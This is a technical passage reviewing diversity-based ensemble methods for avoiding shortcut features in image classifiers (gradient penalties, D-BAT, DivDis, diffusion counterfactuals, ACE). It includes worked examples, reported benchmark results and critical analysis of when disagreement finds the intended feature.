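*Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019) reports the same result for small neural networks. They built two-dimensional datasets with large gaps, so that many boundaries separated the training examples perfectly. Retraining from new random weights gave essentially the same boundary each time.

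They also tried negative correlation learning, an older method that penalises models for making similar predictions on the training data. Two models that give different answers to a labelled example cannot both be right, so this penalty works against accuracy. When the penalty was weak, the two models had identical decision boundaries, and when it was strong, one of them did no better than random guessing. At a carefully chosen strength in between, the boundaries moved apart where there was training data but kept the same shape in the gaps between the data.

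Researchers can therefore measure diversity by how each model's output would change if the input changed slightly, or by the models' answers to unlabelled inputs, but not by their answers to labelled examples.

### Penalising similar gradients

A model's input gradient, ∇f(x), lists how much its output changes for a small change in each number of the input x. For a linear model, it is simply the weights. If two models have gradients that point the same way, they respond to the same parts of the input. Teney and colleagues penalise this similarity. They train all the models at once to minimise

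Σᵢ loss(fᵢ) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₓ ∇fᵢ(x) · ∇fⱼ(x).

The first sum is the ordinary training loss of every model. The second runs over all pairs of models and all training examples, and λ sets its strength. The gradient is of the score for the model's top class. The method needs no unlabelled data.

Gradients at training examples matter for new inputs because, for a small step h away from a training example x,

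f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + h · ∇f(x).

All the models fit the label at x, so their outputs there are about the same. If their gradients differ, their outputs diverge as inputs move away from the training data. Ross and colleagues had earlier used a similar penalty, the squared cosine of the angle between two models' gradients. They showed that when small random noise is added to an input, the cosine equals the correlation between the resulting changes in the two outputs. Two models with gradients at right angles therefore respond independently, but this holds only for small changes to the input.

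Ross and colleagues tested their penalty by training on the half of each dataset closest to the origin and evaluating on the other half. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Compared with random restarts, the penalty raised AUC from 0.87 to 0.96 on one dataset and from 0.92 to 0.96 on another, but by 0.01 or less on the other three.

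Teney and colleagues ran their main test on the four-block collages, in which ordinary models relied only on the MNIST digit. The other blocks showed house numbers, clothing and vehicles. Each of the four test sets had only one informative block. The table gives the accuracy of whichever model in the collection did best on each test set, so the numbers in a row can come from different models.

| Collection | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
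|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 models, no penalty | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 models, penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 models, penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models, penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained with only that block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

With the penalty, each of the four blocks was learned by some models, and the best model for one block usually did little better than chance on the others.

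However, two models can satisfy the penalty while both relying on the digit. Suppose an input has three numbers, two from pixels of the digit and one from a pixel of the vehicle, and each predicts the label. A model with weights (1, 0, 0) and a model with weights (0, 1, 0) have gradients whose dot product is zero, although both use the digit. Only a third model, with a gradient at right angles to both, would have to use the vehicle. Real images have far more pixels, which probably explains why the method needs so many models.

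When Teney and colleagues trained the models one after another, each new model used another pixel of the digit and none moved to a different part of the image, which also fits the loophole. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) tried the penalty with only two models on images that each combined two digits. Neither model learned either digit well when the penalty was strong, and the two models hardly differed when it was weaker.

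The gains on natural photographs were smaller. Learning from Failure scored 63.0% on the photographs of six actions in unusual places. Teney and colleagues built a stronger baseline that scored 62.0% on them without debiasing. The best of 64 such models scored 64.9% without the penalty on gradient similarity and 67.1% with it. But penalising the size of the gradients instead gave 67.0%, so diversity may not be the reason for the improvement.

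They used the test set to choose both the penalty's strength and the best model, so these figures show what a perfect choice would achieve. One check suggests the choice was not just luck. On PACS, a set of photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings, they picked the model that did best on paintings after training on the other three styles. They then used it to detect horses and people in a different dataset, where its AUC was 0.80, against 0.75 for the best model trained without the penalty.

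### Disagreeing on unlabelled inputs

Pagliardini and colleagues compare the models' answers directly, on unlabelled inputs that need not follow the correlation in the training data. Their method is called D-BAT, for "diversity by disagreement training":

1. Train a first model by standard training, then freeze it.
2. Train a second model on the labelled data, with an added penalty for agreeing with the first model on the unlabelled inputs.
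3. Train any further models in the same way, averaging the penalty over all the earlier models.

With two classes, the penalty for one unlabelled input is

A = −log( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ),

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. The sum in brackets is the probability that the two models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The second model minimises its loss on the labelled data plus α times this penalty.

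Suppose the first model gives class 1 a probability of 0.9. If the second model also gives it 0.9, the sum is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the penalty is −ln 0.18 = 1.71. If the second model gives it 0.5, the sum is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. If the second model gives it 0.1, the sum is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and the penalty falls to 0.20.

This closes the loophole in the gradient penalty, because a model that uses different pixels of the same digit still gives the same answers on most unlabelled images and is still penalized. That may be why training one model after another worked here but not for Teney and colleagues. Pagliardini and colleagues advise against training the models at the same time, because doing so can lose the simplest solution, which may be the intended one.

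D-BAT provably finds the second feature in a very simple case. Let colour c and shape s each be 0 or 1. In the labelled data both always equal the label, so the only inputs (c, s) are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The first model predicts c. The proof assumes the unlabelled inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), on which the first model answers 1 and 0. To disagree, the second model has to answer 0 and 1, which are the values of s.

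The proof depends on having only four possible inputs. With these inputs, the rule "follow the colour on labelled data and reverse it on unlabelled data" gives the same answers as "follow the shape". In real images, the two rules are different, and a network that can tell the two datasets apart might learn the first one. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails to find diverse features when distinguishing the datasets is easier than learning a second feature.

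This makes α hard to choose. The experiments used values from 1 down to 0.000001, with smaller values for larger networks, which can more easily disagree in such ways. A large α is also harmful if the first model is already right on most unlabelled inputs, because the second model can then disagree on those inputs only by being wrong.

The table gives test accuracy for the better of two models. The first three datasets have complete correlation between the shortcut and the label. Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours in images from a new hospital. In the last column, the unlabelled inputs come from a different source than the test data.

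| Dataset | Standard training | D-BAT, unlabelled test inputs | D-BAT, other unlabelled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digits and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digits and vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

(For the last column, Colored MNIST had only five digits, and standard training scored 27.1%.) Accuracy hardly changed on a sixth dataset, which contains household and office objects in different visual styles.

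On the digits and vehicles, the second model's result depended heavily on the unlabelled inputs. It reached 73.3% when those inputs were composites of digits with cars and trucks in all combinations, but only 58.0% when animals and other objects replaced the cars and trucks.

Pagliardini and colleagues selected the better model by its accuracy on labelled validation data. For the completely correlated datasets, the shortcut was random in that data, so their results already rely on a lot of the information needed to tell the shortcut from the intended feature.

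The gain on Camelyon17 is harder to explain. The best penalty weight α there was 0.000001. The derivative of the unweighted penalty with respect to the second model's logit never exceeds 1, so the gradient from an unlabelled image is at most a millionth as large as the gradient from a badly misclassified labelled one. Such a small gradient probably does not account for all of the 13-point improvement.

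### Independent heads instead of opposite ones

DivDis, a method by Lee and colleagues, trains a single network with several output heads that share everything except the last layer. Each head has to fit the labelled data, and each pair of heads has to give statistically independent answers on unlabelled inputs. Lee and colleagues chose independence rather than constant disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite of another head's answer uses the same feature in reverse.

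The measure of dependence is mutual information,

I = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where the sum runs over every pair of answers, p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled inputs on which the first head answers a and the second answers b, and p(a) and p(b) are the overall shares of those answers. In training, p(a, b) is the average over a batch of the product of the two heads' probabilities.

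For example, take 100 unlabelled inputs on which two heads are certain of their answers:

| | Second head: 1 | Second head: 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First head: 1 | 40 | 10 |
| First head: 0 | 10 | 40 |

Each head answers 1 half the time, so independent heads would have 25 inputs in each cell. The mutual information is

2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193.

The next table shows how this measure and D-BAT's penalty change with the share of answers that differ. Each head still answers 1 on half the examples. For D-BAT, each model gives its answer a probability of 90%, because the penalty would be infinite if two models agreed with certainty.

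| Inputs with different answers | Mutual information | Average D-BAT penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 1.71 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.20 |

D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the models disagree on every unlabelled input, while mutual information is lowest when they disagree on half. The better choice for a given task depends on the mix rate, which is the share of unlabelled inputs on which the shortcut and the intended feature give different answers.

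A head can also make the mutual information zero by giving the same answer to every unlabelled input. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues add a term that compares the overall share of each predicted label with the expected share p(y):

R = Σ p(a) log [ p(a) / p(y = a) ].

If the designers expect the two classes to be equally common, R is ln 2, or about 0.69, for a head that always predicts 1, and zero for a head that predicts 1 half the time. The total loss is the sum of each head's loss on the labelled data, λ₁ times the mutual information between each pair of heads, and λ₂ times R for each head. A training step takes about twice the time and memory of a standard one.

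The designers have to supply p(y), the expected label frequencies, for instance by copying those of the training data. An inaccurate guess did limited harm, since worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still close to 80% when p(y) was set to only 10% for one class. The term that uses p(y) raised worst-group accuracy from 77.5% to 82.4% on the completely correlated Waterbirds and made little clear difference elsewhere.

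### What DivDis found under complete correlation

For the main test, Lee and colleagues removed all the conflicting examples from the training sets of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They used the original validation images or sentences as unlabelled inputs, then used 16 labels to choose between two heads. In the first CelebA task, the model predicts whether the mouth is slightly open, with lipstick as the shortcut. In the second, it predicts whether annotators marked the person as attractive, with smiling as the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

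| Dataset | Guessing | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.0% | 7.0% | 26.5% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA, open mouth | 50.0% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA, attractive | 50.0% | 41.1% | 59.8% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| MultiNLI | 33.3% | 22.8% | 40.5% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis had unlabelled inputs that broke the correlation and the other methods did not, so the table mostly shows how much such inputs help. A fairer comparison gives the other methods labelled target examples too. Lee and colleagues added up to 128 of these to standard training, and also used them to retrain the last layer of a network trained on the completely correlated data. DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either method with 128, but it also had the unlabelled inputs.

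A separate experiment on Waterbirds tested whether choosing a head is enough without training the heads to differ. An ordinary ensemble of two models reached 34.8% worst-group accuracy, and choosing the better model raised this only to 36.0%. Lee and colleagues' version of the gradient penalty scored 33.4%. It is unclear why two ordinary models scored so much higher than the 7.0% reported for one, though the set-ups probably differed.

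On the images combining digits and vehicles, DivDis reached over 75% accuracy when the vehicle was the intended feature, while standard training, Just Train Twice and group DRO did no better than guessing. D-BAT's accuracy on similar images was close to that of DivDis, at 73.3%.

A more realistic test used chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in the chest, so a model can use the drain as a shortcut for detecting the condition. DivDis raised AUC from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain and left it nearly unchanged for those with one (0.904 and 0.902). The gain is small, and Lee and colleagues had selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which required knowing about the drains in advance.

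DivDis scored 90.4% on Camelyon17 with unlabelled images from a hospital that was not in the training data. The best of five other methods that use unlabelled data scored 86.7%.

When some training examples conflict with the shortcut, DivDis depends less than Just Train Twice on group labels for choosing its settings. On the original Waterbirds, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% when tuned on worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, and 81.0% when tuned on average accuracy, which does not. Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. On CelebA, DivDis scored 55.0% either way, while Just Train Twice scored 81.1% with group labels and 40.6% without them.

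The number of heads matters when there are more than two features. Lee and colleagues ran DivDis and the gradient penalty on the four-block collages at the original size of 16 × 16 pixels and at 32 × 32. The table again gives the best model or head for each block.

| Method | Image size | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, 16 models | 16 × 16 | 99.7% | 86.3% | 65.9% | 60.8% |
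| Gradient penalty, 16 models | 32 × 32 | 99.8% | 49.6% | 52.0% | 49.7% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 16 × 16 | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 32 × 32 | 96.5% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 52.7% |

The gradient penalty failed on the larger images, perhaps because extra pixels give the models more ways to have different gradients while using the same digit. Image size barely affected DivDis, but unlike the gradient penalty, DivDis used unlabelled collages in which the four blocks were unrelated. Neither version of DivDis learned much about the vehicles.

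### Choosing a hypothesis

The labelled training data cannot show which hypothesis is right, since all of them fit it. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose.

The first is to label a random sample of the unlabelled inputs and keep the head with the highest accuracy on it. People can do this labelling before training starts, but many labels are wasted, because labelling an input on which the heads agree doesn't help to choose between them. If two heads differ on only 10% of inputs, one needs 29 random labels for a 95% chance of including at least one input on which they differ.

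Fewer labels are needed if one sorts the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ and labels only those with the largest differences. On the composites of digits and vehicles, one label was enough. However, the labelling has to wait until the heads are trained, and the selected inputs may be unusual or ambiguous ones that are difficult for people to label.

Lee and colleagues also give a bound for random labels. With N heads, and a gap of Δ between the error rates of the best and second-best, the best head wins with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of labels is

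m = 2 (log 2N − log δ) / Δ².

For two heads and δ = 0.05, this is 36 labels if the gap is 50 points and 877 if it is 10 points. The number of heads matters much less, because the number of labels grows only with its logarithm. Choosing from a large collection may still take many labels, since its best two models are likely to be similar.

The third way uses no new labels. A person looks at heat maps of the parts of an image each head responds to, then picks the head that responds to the right part. For the composites, a single training image was enough, because one head's heat map covered the digit and the other's covered the vehicle. This case is unusually easy because the two features are in different places. A digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so heat maps would hardly help a person distinguish a head that uses colour from one that uses shape.

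Teney and colleagues list other sources of information, such as pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature of interest. They see an advantage in not needing any of this until after training, because designers can then use whatever information they have.

These methods can only choose among the hypotheses that training found. In the larger collages, the best of the four DivDis heads scored 52.7% on vehicles, so no number of labels could have raised the result above that. Networks trained on smaller collages in which only the vehicle was informative reached 68.7%. A low score after disambiguation can therefore mean either that too few labels were available or that no head had learned the intended feature. Telling these apart requires enough labels to measure the best head's accuracy, which is more than picking the best head requires.

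### Generated images in place of unlabelled data

D-BAT and DivDis need unlabelled inputs that break the correlation, which may be hard to collect. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*, tried generating them with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into new ones. They trained it only on images whose features were completely correlated, but some of the images it generated combined features in new ways.

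One of their datasets was UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. They selected training images in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the same two-class label. When they trained an ordinary ensemble of 100 networks on these images, every network relied on ethnicity. They then trained further ensembles of 100 networks to disagree on either real photographs with new combinations of features or generated images. They tried five measures of disagreement, and the table shows four of them. KL divergence measures how far apart two models' predicted probabilities are, and the distance measure compares each model with the ensemble's average.

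| Measure | Relying on ethnicity, real images | Relying on ethnicity, generated images | Accuracy, real images | Accuracy, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary ensemble) | 100% | 100% | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Mutual information | 92% | 98% | 90.3% | 88.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 81% | 99% | 90.4% | 89.7% |
| Absolute distance | 63% | 62% | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| KL divergence | 59% | 54% | 60.4% | 58.8% |

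The measures that moved the most models away from ethnicity also lowered accuracy the most. Accuracy was measured on new photographs in which age, gender and ethnicity were completely correlated, as in the training data, so a model could do well by using any of the three. An average of 58.8% on a two-class task is not far above guessing, so many of the models that stopped relying on ethnicity had probably not learned age or gender well either.

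Scimeca and colleagues tested each model on one set of images per feature and counted it as relying on the feature with the highest score. This method may hide models that are only guessing, because a model that guesses on all three sets will still score highest on one of them and can be counted as relying on age.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023), a fuller version of the work, examines when to stop training the diffusion model. The researchers used a nearly perfect classifier to count new combinations in generated images of simple coloured shapes. Early in training, the diffusion model produced many new combinations but poor images. Late in training, it reproduced the training data so closely that few new combinations remained. The useful period lay in between, and its timing varied by dataset.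 They used 100 passes through the data for the shapes, 800 for UTKFace and 1,200 for CelebA.

This version used only 3,000 generated images per dataset and adjusted the strength of each disagreement measure. Accuracy fell less, but what the models relied on also changed less. On UTKFace, the best result with generated images came from absolute distance, which left 77% of the models relying on ethnicity and reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 81.6%. With real images, the same measure left 62% relying on ethnicity, and accuracy was 84.7%. On CelebA, where the shortcut was pale skin and the other feature was an oval face, for every measure at least 91% of the models kept the shortcut with generated images and at least 86% with real ones.

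Scimeca and colleagues write that this kind of diversification is enough to remove dependence on the shortcut. Their figures support a weaker claim, that a minority of models in a large ensemble rely on something else. That could be enough for disambiguation if one of those models had learned the intended feature well, but averages over 100 models do not show whether any had.

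## When does disagreement find the intended feature?

Models can disagree in many ways, and most of them are useless. With two classes, there are about a million ways to label 20 new inputs, only one of which the designers want. A flexible enough network could fit the labelled data and still produce any of these labellings.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that requiring models to differ from one another is not enough to identify the intended feature. Suppose that four unlabelled inputs all belong to class 0, so the right answers are 0000. Seven models answer 0101, 0011, 0110, 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001. Any two of them agree on at most half of the inputs, but none gets more than half right. Benoit and colleagues use a construction from error-correcting codes to extend this to 2N − 1 models on N inputs,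 which works when N is a power of two but not for every N. With 1,024 unlabelled inputs, 2,047 models could all disagree with each other this much and do no better than guessing.

Networks are more likely to learn some labellings than others, however. To test whether a model's answers follow a learnable pattern, Benoit and colleagues trained two new networks on those answers and measured how often the two agreed on other images. The images were CIFAR-10 photographs sorted into two groups of five classes, and the shortcut was a second labelling that networks learn easily. The agreement was 0.82 for models found by D-BAT and 0.81 for those found by DivDis, close to the 0.83 for the real classes and well above the 0.63 for random labels. Yet the D-BAT and DivDis models classified only 60.1% and 57.3% of test images correctly, so the pattern they had learned was not the intended one.

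### The mix rate

Whether disagreement leads to the intended feature depends partly on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled inputs on which the shortcut and the intended feature disagree. Benoit and colleagues instead use the "spurious ratio", which is one minus the mix rate.

Suppose the first model follows the shortcut. A second model that follows the intended feature will disagree with it on a share of the unlabelled inputs equal to the mix rate, m. But D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the models disagree on every input, and DivDis's is lowest when they disagree on half, if the classes are balanced. A second model that disagrees with the shortcut on a share d of the inputs must get a share of at least |d − m| of the inputs wrong. The table gives this minimum error for models that minimise each penalty completely.

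| Mix rate | D-BAT (d = 1) | DivDis (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |

In practice the models also have to fit the labelled data, which makes it harder for them to disagree on unlabelled inputs that look like the labelled ones. Real errors can therefore be smaller than these when the penalty has a low weight.

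### A two-dimensional example

Benoit and colleagues show the same effect with points in a square, where both coordinates run from −1 to 1. The intended rule assigns class 1 if x₁ > 0, so its boundary is a vertical line through the centre. The shortcut assigns class 1 if x₂ < 0, so its boundary is horizontal. All the labelled points lie in the top-left and bottom-right quarters, where the two rules agree. The rules conflict in the other two quarters. Every model's boundary is a straight line through the centre, and the first model is fixed to the shortcut. For a fair comparison, Benoit and colleagues use a version of DivDis that trains its models one after another, as D-BAT does.

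At a mix rate of 1, all the unlabelled points lie in the two quarters where the rules conflict. To disagree with the shortcut everywhere, D-BAT's second model has to output 1 throughout the top-right quarter and 0 throughout the bottom-left. Several lines separate the quarters this way, but only the vertical one also fits the labels, so D-BAT recovers the intended rule. DivDis's second model has to disagree on only half of the points. It learns the diagonal rule x₁ > x₂, which fits every label but misclassifies half of the unlabelled points.

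At a mix rate of 0.5, the unlabelled points cover the whole square evenly. The vertical line now disagrees with the shortcut on exactly half of them, so DivDis finds it. To disagree everywhere, D-BAT's second model would have to be the shortcut reversed, x₂ > 0, which gets every labelled point wrong. In the proof, the models assign every prediction a probability of 0 or 1, so agreeing on a single point makes the penalty infinite, and D-BAT learns this useless rule. In practice, this happens only if the penalty is weighted heavily enough to outweigh the loss on the labelled points.

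The DivDis boundary turns gradually between these mix rates. At a mix rate of 0.75, the shortcut and the intended feature conflict on three quarters of the points, but DivDis has to disagree with the shortcut on half of all points, so it gets a third of the conflicting points wrong. Experiments with 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points agreed with the analysis for both straight lines and small networks. The original DivDis, which trains its heads together, also found the intended rule at a mix rate of 0.5 but not at 1.

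### The same test on images

In their image experiments, Benoit and colleagues combined digits with either vehicles or clothes. The digit was the shortcut, and it correlated perfectly with the label in the labelled data. They then varied the mix rate of the unlabelled images and tested on images in which digit and label were unrelated. D-BAT again did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, and moving away from a method's best mix rate lowered its accuracy by up to 30 points. As the mix rate approached zero, both methods dropped to chance because the unlabelled images no longer broke the correlation. Tuning the penalty weight separately for each mix rate did not make up for the mismatch between method and mix rate.

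The effect was much smaller on CelebA with hair colour as the label. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis, trained sequentially |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Unlabelled photographs that broke the correlation raised average accuracy by 8 to 13 points. Matching the method to the mix rate added less than 2 points, and the two methods did equally well at a mix rate of 1, where D-BAT should have the advantage. The differences may be larger in the worst group, for which Benoit and colleagues don't report accuracy here. Still, the 30-point losses are probably not typical of natural photographs.

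### Architecture and pretraining

The choice of network can matter as much as the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues ran both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining on the completely correlated Waterbirds and on Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of object. On Office-Home, the models trained on product photographs and clip art and were tested on ordinary photographs.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and average accuracy on Office-Home for six of the ten networks. ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. All the pretraining used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are methods of pretraining without labels.

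| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis | Office-Home, standard | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet50, with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ResNet50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ViT, with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
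| ViT, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |

Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by 10 to 21 points, depending on the method and dataset. No network was best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide for choosing a network, since the MAE network had the highest ImageNet score.

On Office-Home, these differences mostly reflect the quality of the pretrained features, not the effect of disagreement. Standard training alone scored between 5% and 76% across the ten networks. D-BAT never improved on it by much more than 6 points, and DivDis did worse than standard training with seven of the ten.

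On Waterbirds, whether disagreement worked depended on the network. DivDis raised worst-group accuracy from 30.1% to 70.5% with the usual ResNet50, but lowered it from 33.1% to 22.7% with a vision transformer pretrained on the same labelled images. Without pretraining, neither method got above 25%. This supports the suspicion that networks often learn the intended feature during pretraining and debiasing then brings it out. Even the best DivDis result is below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported, perhaps because Benoit and colleagues turned off its data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and used a different copy of the dataset.

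In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues found that the best network depends on the unlabelled data. For the two groups of CIFAR-10 classes, they identified two shortcuts that fitted every labelled image, one favoured by a plain fully connected network and the other by a ResNet18. They then ran D-BAT with two sets of unlabelled images. In the first set, the fully connected network's shortcut conflicted with the intended feature on every image and the ResNet18's on half of them. The fully connected network scored 89.2% and the ResNet18 56.7%. In the second set, the shortcuts had the opposite roles, and the fully connected network scored 55.4% and the ResNet18 77.0%. D-BAT's first model learns whichever shortcut its architecture favours, so the mix rate that matters is the one for that shortcut, which a designer won't know without knowing the shortcut.

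### More than two hypotheses

Training more than two models did little to help find the intended feature in experiments by Benoit and colleagues. They used the second-best network for each method and dataset, and chose the best model using the test labels. On Waterbirds, D-BAT's best model stayed at 57.1% from two models to five, and each later model scored about 45%. DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. On Office-Home, D-BAT gained 0.7 points and DivDis lost almost 3. With 64 heads, DivDis did considerably worse on Waterbirds, possibly because averaging the penalty over all 2,016 pairs of heads makes it hard to optimise.

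Waterbirds has only two features that matter, the bird and the background, so a third head has no obvious third feature to learn. But the four-block collages needed at least four heads or models. The results of Benoit and colleagues therefore show that extra heads don't make up for a poor choice of network, but not that two heads are always enough.

### Disagreeing only where the heads already differ

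Benoit and colleagues suggest that new methods should adapt to the unlabelled data. One that partly does so is ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, described by Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Designers give ACE a lower bound on the mix rate instead of an exact value, and ACE pushes the heads apart on only that share of the unlabelled inputs. With two heads, each training step works as follows:

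1. Compute the ordinary loss of both heads on a batch of labelled examples.
2. For each input in an unlabelled batch, compute the probability that the heads answer (0, 1), meaning 0 from head 1 and 1 from head 2, and the probability that they answer (1, 0).
3. Select the k inputs most likely to get (0, 1) and the k most likely to get (1, 0). The bound determines k.
4. Treat these pairs of answers as if they were labels, and train both heads on them.

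The extra loss is

(1/k) Σ [−log p₁(0) − log p₂(1)] + (1/k) Σ [−log p₁(1) − log p₂(0)],

where the first sum runs over the inputs selected for (0, 1) and the second over those selected for (1, 0). Here p₁(0) is the probability that head 1 gives to class 0. The unlabelled batches had 64 inputs, so a bound of 0.5, split evenly, selects 16 inputs for each pair of answers, and a bound of 0.1 selects 3.

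Take four unlabelled inputs and k = 1:

| Input | Head 1, class 1 | Head 2, class 1 | Probability of (0, 1) | Probability of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

ACE selects B for (0, 1) and A for (1, 0). The loss on A is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.4 = 1.02, mostly from head 2, so training mainly moves head 2 toward class 0. Inputs C and D have no effect. D-BAT would penalise the heads heavily for agreeing on C, even if the shortcut and the intended feature also agree on C.

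### Why the selection can work

The linear toy model suggests why small differences between the initially similar heads point to the right inputs. With feature strengths of 1 and 2 and weights close to (5, 10), both heads output about 25 on an aligned input of class +1 and about −15 on a conflicting one. They follow the shortcut both times, but are less certain when the intended feature points the other way. The probability of a given disagreement is at most about e⁻¹⁵ on the conflicting input and e⁻²⁵ on the aligned one. Both are tiny, but ACE uses only the ranking, so it selects conflicting inputs. The pairs of answers then push the head that initially relied slightly less on the shortcut toward the intended feature, and the other head further toward the shortcut.

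A model can be uncertain about real inputs for other reasons, such as poor lighting in a photograph. *Active Learning of Robust Models* describes a related problem with using a model's uncertainty to choose which inputs to label.

In the toy example of *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026), a model that has learned a spurious correlation is confidently wrong in regions with little training data, so its uncertainty does not reveal its mistakes. Merely ambiguous inputs could likewise outrank the conflicting ones in ACE's selection, and training on the selected answers would then reinforce the error. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) warns of the same problem in two older methods that train on their own guesses, where spurious correlations cause wrong guesses that spread during training. ACE reduces the risk by starting with a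 bound of zero and raising it after each pass through the data, so it selects few inputs early on.

Daniels and colleagues give two more reasons to prefer ACE. First, training the heads to be confident moves their boundaries into gaps between clusters of inputs, where the boundaries of human concepts may also lie. Second, ACE trains both heads at once, whereas D-BAT freezes its first model. If neither feature is clearly easier, that first model may rely on a mixture of the two, and disagreeing with a mixture does not isolate either feature.

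### What the bound guarantees

The main theoretical argument for ACE is that its loss is a proper scoring rule at any mix rate above the bound. A loss is proper in this sense if no other answers score better than the right ones, where one head follows the intended feature and the other follows the shortcut. ACE's loss is proper above the bound because the selected inputs can then all be ones on which the two features conflict. D-BAT's loss is proper only at a mix rate of 1, and DivDis's only when the features are independent on the unlabelled inputs, which for balanced classes means a mix rate of 0.5.

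If the bound is too high, the guarantee fails. If 10 of 100 unlabelled inputs conflict, a bound of 0.5 selects 50 inputs, so at least 40 of them get a wrong label for one of the heads.

Each of the two kinds of conflict also needs to be common enough on its own. In the completely correlated version of CelebA at a mix rate of 0.5, one kind made up 49% of the unlabelled photographs and the other only 1%. Even a bound of 0.1, split evenly, would require 5% of each. For such data, Daniels and colleagues select the most likely disagreements from both kinds together. This version did better on the unbalanced datasets and worse on the balanced ones, so designers need some idea of the balance to choose between the two.

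A loss can be proper and still fail to find the right features. Daniels and colleagues point out that standard training is trivially proper, since two heads that both follow the shortcut fit the labels just as well as two that differ. A low bound has a milder form of the same weakness. If every input conflicts and the bound is 0.1, the heads can agree on 90% of inputs without penalty.

### Estimating the bound

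Designers who do not know the mix rate can estimate a bound by training ACE with several values and comparing the loss on held-out labelled and unlabelled data. ACE averages its loss over the selected inputs, so in theory the loss stays about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate. It then rises because the selected inputs include some on which the features agree. Designers choose the highest bound before the loss rises substantially.

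Daniels and colleagues tried this on four image datasets. The loss gave a very strong signal on the two composite datasets and a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA. But they knew the true mix rates and test accuracy when they set the threshold for a "substantial" rise, so their results are an optimistic estimate of what someone could do without that knowledge. They also call the threshold somewhat ad hoc, and the procedure takes many training runs.

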